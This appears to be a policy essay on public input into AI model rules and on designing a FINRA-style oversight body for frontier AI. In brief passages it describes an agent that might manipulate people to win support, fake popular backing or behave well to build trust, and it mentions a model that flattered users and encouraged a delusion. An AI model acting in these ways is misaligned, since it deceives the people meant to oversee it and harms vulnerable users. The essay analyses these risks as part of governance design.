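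A thousand members of the public had produced a complete constitution that performed at least as well as Anthropic's own on the company's tests, but Anthropic did not adopt it for its products. The company took one principle from it, about respecting the needs of people with disabilities, and added that to the constitution for its Claude 3 models in 2024. Using so little of it may have been reasonable for an early experiment with small models, but it shows how much discretion the company kept.

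In 2025, OpenAI tested whether people agreed with its published Model Spec, a long document describing how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people in various countries ranked several possible answers to sensitive questions a user might ask and explained their preferences. OpenAI then used an AI model to check whether the Spec would favour the same answers. Participants mostly agreed with the Spec. Where they did not, staff drafted amendments, adopted some, postponed others and rejected a few.

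Ranking real answers is probably easier for people than writing principles, and it shows what they would want in a particular case. But OpenAI chose the questions and used its own software to interpret the disagreements, and its staff decided which ones mattered. The sample was also far too small to represent hundreds of millions of users in any detail. With 1,000 people spread over, say, 20 countries, each country would have about 50, and a result of 50% there would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

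Microsoft AI, the division that builds Microsoft's own models, did not draw a sample at all. On 14 September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct for its models and let anyone comment for six weeks. The draft sets four constraints, which Rosenbacke and colleagues list. A model must never:

- resist correction or shutdown
- expand the scope of its work without authorisation
- adopt goals that nobody gave it
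- hide its reasoning from human auditors

Open comment costs little to run and lets specialists point out loopholes, but like the HFEA's online questionnaire, it is a poor measure of what the public thinks. The company can make up for some of this by publishing the comments and explaining which ones changed the text and why it rejected the most common suggestions.

Rosenbacke and colleagues support the rule about shutdown but note that it does not specify who makes that decision. The Anthropic and OpenAI exercises also left open who decides. People gave their views on what a model should say, but not on whether the company should release it. Someone could agree with every rule in the Model Spec and still think a particular model is too dangerous to sell.

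### The missing question about a release

The public has come closest to changing a deployment decision at one of these companies through an unplanned protest. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users who were attached to the old model objected loudly, and within days the company restored it for paying customers.

These users changed the decision faster than any advisory board in this field has. But they were GPT-4o's most enthusiastic customers, and they had influence because they could cancel their subscriptions. A few months earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made the model excessively flattering. Relatives of someone whom the model had encouraged in a delusion would also have had an interest in whether GPT-4o came back, but they could not have put pressure on OpenAI by cancelling a subscription.

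A public consultation on an unreleased model would face the same problems of speed and secrecy as an advisory committee, and it would also show competitors what the model can do. A company could still ask in advance how much added risk would justify holding a model back. A representative group could spend a few weekends each year learning about biological or cyber risks and then answer that question. The executives would have to apply the answer to later models or explain publicly why they had not.

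### Letting affected people authorise an agent

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, August 2026) proposes going much further by giving the people affected by an AI agent control over whether it runs. The agent would receive computing power only for as long as enough of these people support it. The proposal is a mathematical model that draws on earlier schemes for crowdfunding public projects.

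Each affected person receives a budget in a special currency. Over a set period, those who want the agent to run put some of their currency towards authorising it, and those it would harm can put theirs towards halting it. To measure support on each side, the system takes the square root of every contribution, adds the roots and squares the total. Ten small contributions therefore count for much more than one large contribution equal to their sum.

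In Chandra and colleagues' example, five supporters contribute 4 units each, or 20 in all, and one opponent contributes 36. Each side's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. The supporters' total is therefore (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)², or 100, and the opponent's is 6², or 36, so the supporters win by 64 even though the opponent contributed more.

The agent may start only if it has passed independent safety tests, its support reaches a minimum level, and support exceeds opposition by a set margin. It needs a smaller margin to keep running. Suppose the margins are 50 to start and 20 to continue. The agent in the example has a lead of 64, so it can start. If one supporter drops out in the next period, the supporters' total falls to (2 + 2 + 2 + 2)², or 64, and the lead falls to 28, which is enough to continue but not to start. If a second supporter leaves, the total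 falls to 36 and the lead to zero, so the agent stops.

The amount of computing power depends on the size of the lead, up to a safety ceiling that greater support cannot raise. The system grants this computing power through a signed digital licence with an expiry date, and the chips cannot run the agent without one. This would prevent a company from bypassing the decision, as Microsoft did with its early test of GPT-4. But the scheme requires chips with tamper-resistant controls, which so far exist mainly as prototypes, and somebody has to hold the key used to sign the licences.

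Chandra and colleagues accept that companies would not adopt this voluntarily as a product feature. They suggest that a regulator could require it for some agents, a cooperative could choose it for its own, or an AI laboratory could use a reduced version internally. As an incentive, a company that stayed within its licence would have its liability capped at a deposit paid in advance. The deposit would go to anyone the agent harmed.

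### Where the scheme would fail

The square-root rule protects a broad group from one rich opponent but gives much less protection to a few people with a lot to lose. Suppose 1,000 customers would each gain slightly from an agent and contribute 1 unit each, while ten people would suffer badly and contribute 100 each. Each side contributes 1,000 units, but the customers' total is 1,000², or one million, and the opponents' is (10 × 10)², or 10,000, so the customers win by a hundred to one. An agent like Astra, which helps a great many users and may damage a few people's systems, could easily win such a vote.

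Compensation is also limited to people who contributed to the halting side, so someone who had never heard of the agent before it damaged her business would get nothing. If the agent runs, the system spends both sides' contributions on running and overseeing it. An opponent who loses would therefore help pay for the agent she opposed, although part of the mathematical proof seems to assume that she would lose no money.

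The method also requires verifying that each participant is a separate person. If the opponent in the first example split her 36 units among nine false identities with 4 units each, her total would rise from 36 to (9 × 2)², or 324, and she would defeat the five supporters. Chandra and colleagues assume that some other system prevents this.

They regard manipulation by the agent itself as the main unsolved problem. A capable agent could persuade people to support it, create the appearance of popular backing, or behave well long enough to earn a good reputation. Older research on crowdfunding offers no solution because the projects it considers, such as a new bridge, cannot talk to the people deciding whether to fund them. One of their partial remedies is to base compensation on verified events instead of opinion. But harm is hard to verify when it is delayed or spread thinly over many people,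 and they advise against using the scheme's liability system in those cases.

The scheme works best when an agent affects a known set of people and its mistakes are reversible. Chandra and colleagues rate agents that allocate a town's electricity or run experiments in a shared laboratory as strong fits. They rate general-purpose chatbots as a poor fit because nobody can list everyone affected and the worst harms could be catastrophic. They would use the safety ceiling, not this kind of vote, to decide cases that risk catastrophe. Their model takes the ceiling as given, so some other body would have to set it.

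## Who should sit on the board of a frontier AI standards body?

Most of the people who proposed a standards body for frontier AI in 2026 started from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. All of them would involve people from outside the AI companies, but they disagree about whether these should be technical experts, foreign allies, public interest groups or tough overseers whom the companies respect. An outside majority may protect less than it seems to, because a united industry would need only two outsiders' votes to win on a board like FINRA's.

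### How FINRA works

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees it. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, lists the model's key features as compulsory membership, industry funding, and a supervising agency that can direct or veto what the organisation does. Unlike companies in the voluntary schemes that MSI Integrity studied, a brokerage that dislikes a rule can't just leave. FINRA's rules have the force of law, and a firm that loses a case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Congress has used the same model for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

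FINRA's board has 22 governors. Ten come from the industry, 11 are public governors and one is the chief executive. Brokerages elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, one from a mid-size firm and three from large firms. The board appoints the remaining governors from candidates its nominating committee proposes. Terms last three years.

Thomas's split of 12 public and 10 industry governors was right in 2024, when FINRA's board had 23 governors including the chief executive. Under FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), the board can have 22 to 25 members, but the industry always has ten seats, so any extra seats go to public governors.

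In Pitkin's terms, only the seven elected governors have authorisation from anyone outside the board, and it comes from the firms FINRA regulates. At the next election, those firms can vote out a governor who backed an expensive rule, but investors have no such power over a public governor who lets them down. According to FINRA, the board's chair since February 2025 has been Scott Curtis, chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James Financial.

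Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a brokerage, but they may have had one in the past. They include a former chief financial officer of Piper Sandler and a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley. Two others used to run the SEC division that oversees trading. Their knowledge of the business helps them question it, but they may also share its assumptions.

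### Five proposals

Thomas, who has worked in technology start-ups and the White House budget office, first suggested a FINRA for AI in April 2026. The idea gained support on 14 July, when Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a similar US standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before release in the United States.

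In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept the FINRA form but want other people to write the standards and run the tests. Nguyen was a senior AI official at the National Security Agency, and Tabassi held a similar role at the federal standards institute. Yoshino and Lemos draw on their experience on Meta's Oversight Board and want AI companies to submit to independent bodies that decide specific cases. Rosenbacke and colleagues would put a supervisor inside each laboratory and create a small outside body to judge whether companies have said clearly who is in control.

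| Proposal | Seats | Who chooses the members | Powers | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Include independent technical experts and open-source representatives | Left open | Tests models, later as a condition of release | Federal government, agency left open |
| Thomas | Industry governors, plus two or three more independents than that | Developers elect the first group; both groups approve independents | Writes and enforces rules, tests models | An enlarged federal testing centre |
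| Nguyen and colleagues | Some reserved for allied governments and public interest groups | Left open | Certifies companies' processes; others run tests | Possibly the SEC |
| Yoshino and Lemos | Members from around the world | The body itself | Binding decisions with published reasons | None |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | Five to seven, none for a company it judges | Left open | Publishes judgements; separate supervisors can halt work | None at first, later set by law |

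### Experts, allies or the public?

Hassabis wants his standards body to be technically focused and does not give the public seats on its board, although he writes that questions about values and the future economy should not be left to technologists alone. That would be reasonable if the body only measured what models can do, but it would also set the pass mark, which is partly a question of value. Hassabis also suggests that it could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories, which would affect patients waiting for new drugs and workers worried about their jobs.

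He would include open-source representatives because the rules could apply to models that anyone can download. Thomas would leave companies that deploy such models out of the organisation and have the supervising agency regulate them directly. Both arrangements have drawbacks. "Open source" covers both volunteers and very large companies, so a single representative might speak for a competitor of the other members. Without a seat, though, open-source developers would have to rely on the agency to protect them from rules that favour their rivals.

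Thomas also doubts that the board needs eminent scientists, because staff would draft the rules and test the models, while governors would approve rules and settle disputes. He wants governors who understand AI and have political sense and experience of confronting management, more like activist investors than famous academics. This fits FINRA's model, in which the board has to meet only four times a year.

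Nguyen and colleagues give a practical reason for wider membership. They expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to resist safety certificates from an industry-funded American body. They also think the public would distrust a body that tested for cyberattacks and weapons but ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. In their view, seats for allied governments and public interest groups would make the certificates worth more to the companies that earn them.

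Thomas would give foreign developers no vote, partly because their staff could not get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests. This is compatible with giving allied governments a vote, because an allied government is not a foreign competitor. But a South Korean official might still have to leave the room when American governors discussed classified evidence, and would then have to vote based on a summary of it.

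Yoshino and Lemos go further and want members from many regions and cultures because AI, like social media, easily crosses borders. They also want the body to apply standards that a company cannot change for its own convenience, such as a published constitution or international human rights law. In an interview with Lawfare, Yoshino compared the Oversight Board's work to judicial review, with Meta's rules as the statutes. A similar body could rule on whether OpenAI had broken its promise not to deploy a "High" capability model without sufficient safeguards, but it would be less suited to deciding what OpenAI should have promised.

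Reserving a seat for public interest groups raises the question of which groups. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four open letters on AI oversight from July to October. One, about human rights, had 84 signatories, mostly from outside rich countries. Another, about independent testing, was written by researchers at Brookings and the Council on Foreign Relations and had 141. Relatively few people signed more than one letter, and their priorities differed. Pielemeier's organisation helped run the project behind the human rights letter, but the signatures support his point. A rights lawyer in Delhi and a model tester in Washington might both count as civil society, and one board member could not speak for both.

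### Who chooses the outsiders

In the most detailed proposal, from Thomas, a nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each independent governor. The candidate would then need approval from a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent governors. The supervising agency could veto the choice.

This would keep out unqualified people and obvious partisans, but it would also let six of ten industry governors reject a candidate because they expected her to be strict. Thomas wants independents whom the industry respects, but companies may be most likely to respect people who seldom cause them trouble. Someone would also have to choose the first independents before there were any to vote. Thomas suggests that Congress name them in the law or create a selection committee from industry, the agency, civil society and politics.

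Thomas prefers electing the industry governors to giving each company a seat, because an elected governor should be less able to push rules that favour one firm. Elections are better suited to FINRA, where thousands of firms can vote. Thomas would initially limit membership to developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a level he says only a handful of models reach. If five companies filled three seats by majority vote, any three of them could agree on a slate and take every seat. One way to prevent this might be to reserve seats for smaller developers, as FINRA does for small firms.

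Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a body whose board would exclude every laboratory and investment fund that the body judges. Board members would come from AI safety research, a field such as public health, institutional investment, law or supervision, and an industry that uses AI. Only a majority of the other members could remove a member. No funder could provide more than 20% of the budget, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could together pay for at most 60%.

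### Ten industry votes and twelve public ones

Suppose a standards body's board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors, and a developer appeals to it after staff refuse to approve a model. A majority is 12 votes, so if all 10 industry governors support the developer, they can overturn the refusal with the votes of just two public governors. On FINRA's actual board, the 10 industry governors also need two of the other 12 votes, and the chief executive holds one of those 12.

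Industry governors can block a measure even more easily. If they all oppose a stricter test, it needs the votes of all 12 public governors to pass. If one public governor votes with the industry, the vote ties 11 to 11 and the test fails. The industry therefore has more power if companies can release models until the board votes to stop them than if they need the board's approval first.

If each public governor independently has a 10% chance of siding with the industry, there is a 34% chance that at least two of the 12 do so (1 − 0.9¹² − 12 × 0.1 × 0.9¹¹) and a 72% chance that at least one does. The 10% is invented, and real governors hear the same arguments, so they may change sides together. But the example shows that public governors who each rarely side with the industry can still lose to it quite often.

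Enlarging the board while keeping the same margin makes it easier for industry to win a vote. Thomas wants independents to outnumber industry governors by two or three. With either margin, industry governors who vote together need two more votes for a majority, whatever the size of the board. On a board of five independents and three industry governors, they have only five people to persuade instead of 12, and their chance of finding two votes falls to 8%. Independents would have to outnumber them by six to make them find four votes.

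Reserved seats help most when they are added to the board's existing seats. The table assumes that reserved members never side with the industry and that every other public governor still has a 10% chance of doing so. It also includes a board on which one named public governor can veto any release.

| Board | Outside votes needed to overturn a refusal | Chance | Outside votes needed to block a stricter test | Chance |
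|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 industry, 12 public | 2 | 34% | 1 | 72% |
| Same size, 4 of the 12 public seats reserved | 2 | 19% | 1 | 57% |
| 4 reserved seats added, making 26 | 4 | 3% | 3 | 11% |
| 10 industry, 12 public, one with a veto on releases | 2, including the veto-holder | 7% | 1 | 72% |
| 3 industry, 5 public | 2 | 8% | 1 | 41% |

Reserved members might not be so reliable. A French official could side with the industry to protect Mistral, and a digital rights group might oppose a test that would keep powerful models from the public. The industry may also split, since a developer could welcome a delay to a competitor's model. Industry governors are more likely to vote together on a rule that would cost all their companies money.

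The veto does a lot to prevent a bad release, but it doesn't help the board adopt a stricter test. A developer would also need a way to appeal it.

These arrangements also change who would answer for a harmful release. If the board approved it by 12 votes to 10, any of the 12, including the two public governors, could have changed the outcome, whereas no single governor could have done so if the vote was 15 to 7. A reserved member would answer to the government or charity that sent her, which could replace her but would judge her by its own interests. A governor with a veto would have to explain every release she let through, and the other 21 might then worry less about their own votes.

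### The objection to committees

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the owner of a decision must be a person, "not a committee, function, or title", because responsibility can get lost in a committee. They would therefore not accept "the board decided" as an explanation. Before anyone acted on a decision, they would require a written record of who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided and whether the decision could be reversed. The record would also name anyone who overrode a warning.

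A standards body could partly answer this objection by having one officer sign each approval, as an FDA director does, and leaving the board to set rules and hear appeals. But if the board overturned the officer's refusal, it would be responsible for the release, and its members would need to publish their votes and reasons.

The supervisor in their plan would be an independent team working inside each laboratory with the same access as an employee. Anthropic promised outside evaluators that level of access in September 2026, and OpenAI committed to the same step. Rosenbacke and colleagues would add independent pay, from a fund to which all the laboratories contribute, and stop authority. One person who does not report to the chief executive would hold it. It would cover a short published list of actions:

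- starting a training run above a set size
- releasing a model above a set level of capability
- letting AI agents operate outside a sealed test environment

A supervisor on site could act on strange network traffic like that which OpenAI's engineers saw in May, whereas a board that meets quarterly would probably hear about it afterwards. An emergency stop would be brief, and only an independent body could extend it. The laboratory would have a right to a fast appeal.

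At first, the supervisor's authority would come from a contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a laboratory could withdraw from the contract if an order to stop threatened years of work, and they expect lasting oversight to need legislation. Three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have some interest in persuading companies to keep records of their decisions.

### Taking the standards and tests away from the board

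Nguyen and colleagues suspect that no choice of board members will guarantee independence. They warn of "composition drift", in which public members' changing conflicts of interest pull a board away from the public's priorities. They also compare companies that fund their own evaluators to banks that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

They would therefore separate three jobs. People with no industry funding would define what counts as safe. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools. Institutions such as RAND, which has long experience of classified research, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, would test the models. Companies would have to commit money and access together for several years, including access to unreleased models, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

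Under this arrangement, two friendly governors could not weaken a test that someone else had written. But it would create another version of the problem of many hands. If a dangerous model passed, the testers could blame the standard, the people who wrote it could blame the testers, and the board could say it had relied on both.

Funding from outside the industry is also hard to find. Thomas proposes a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. Congress would set upper and lower limits on the levy. This would make the body less dependent on any one developer. But Google and Microsoft both sell computing power and build AI models, so the levy would not satisfy Nguyen and colleagues, who want no AI company's money to influence the standards.

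The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter from researchers and testing organisations, sets a stricter rule for evaluators than FINRA does for its governors. AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds. The signatories also want several organisations to test each company and to be free to publish their disagreements.

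### Who would supervise the body?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan that would have put the SEC in charge, according to a Bloomberg report that Thomas cites. The SEC has unmatched experience of overseeing self-regulatory organisations, but Thomas thinks it lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge tests for cyber or biological threats. He prefers to build up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body. That has risks too. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the center's director resigned in July after about three months and that people believed the center had lost influence within the administration.

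Thomas expects any agency to follow the president's wishes after *Trump v. Slaughter*, so he would protect the private board instead. Its members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. This would stop the president from dismissing a member who votes to delay a favoured company's model, but it would also leave outsiders no way to remove one who approves a reckless release.

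The agency would approve the organisation's budget and all new rules, and could demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline. If the response was inadequate, the agency could write the rule itself. It could also punish the organisation for failing to enforce its rules, or take action directly against a developer. Thomas expects these threats to keep the industry regulating itself, because companies would rather write the rules than have the government do it.

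### Would the companies capture it?

Critics of the idea point to FINRA's record. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over small investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply properly. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but SLCG Economic Consulting found that it did not label any in the first year, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that work on securities disputes, so it is not neutral, but it based its list on public records.

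Kahn reports these complaints alongside broader ones from technology analysts, one of whom called Hassabis's plan "self-serving". FINRA already has more public than industry governors, so a public majority alone does not guarantee strict enforcement.

Thomas replies that every kind of regulator can be captured and that this model offers several checks. Each rule burdens some developers more than others, so at least one company will usually want it enforced against its competitors. Independent governors and the supervising agency add pressure. He also argues that a private body can hire better staff, because good AI engineers cost roughly $1 million a year each by his estimate, and Congress does not let agencies pay civil servants that much.

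The point about staff is strong, because an examiner who does not understand a model can do little to constrain its developer. The argument from rivalry is weaker. Competitors may gladly report one another for breaking a rule, but they share an interest in keeping the rule lenient.

Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but he wanted independent audits of whether companies had met the standards and a precise timetable for making the tests compulsory.

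### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The companies have since gone ahead without a supervisor. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to create it on their own and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

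Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive. The companies had originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The reports did not explain what the authority could do to a company that broke its rules, or how its founders would divide the board seats.

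Most of Thomas's replies about capture do not apply to a body like this, because they rely on compulsory membership, an agency that can write its own rule if the industry's is too weak, and a route to the courts. Even if strict outsiders held a large majority on the authority's board, a founder that disliked a decision could presumably leave, and a developer that never joined would not be bound.

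Competition law may be another obstacle. Thomas wants Congress to let developers coordinate on safety without breaking antitrust law, or the president to sponsor a voluntary agreement that would protect them. Without either, three competitors that agreed to hold back products could be sued, which gives the authority a reason to avoid the subject.

There is still a case for starting this way, since Congress could take years to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that American bank supervision began with an agreement among banks, and the law came later. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house examined members when rumours spread about them, published what it found, and suspended or expelled those that failed. Expulsion mattered because a bank needed the clearing house to do business. An AI developer would not need the authority in the same way unless its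 customers, insurers or cloud providers insisted on membership.

The companies could have trouble even with certifying auditors, the simplest of the planned tasks. Under the White House Accord, all three founders are due to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. If the authority launches in 2027, it will have to decide whether to certify firms that its founders have already chosen and begun to pay.
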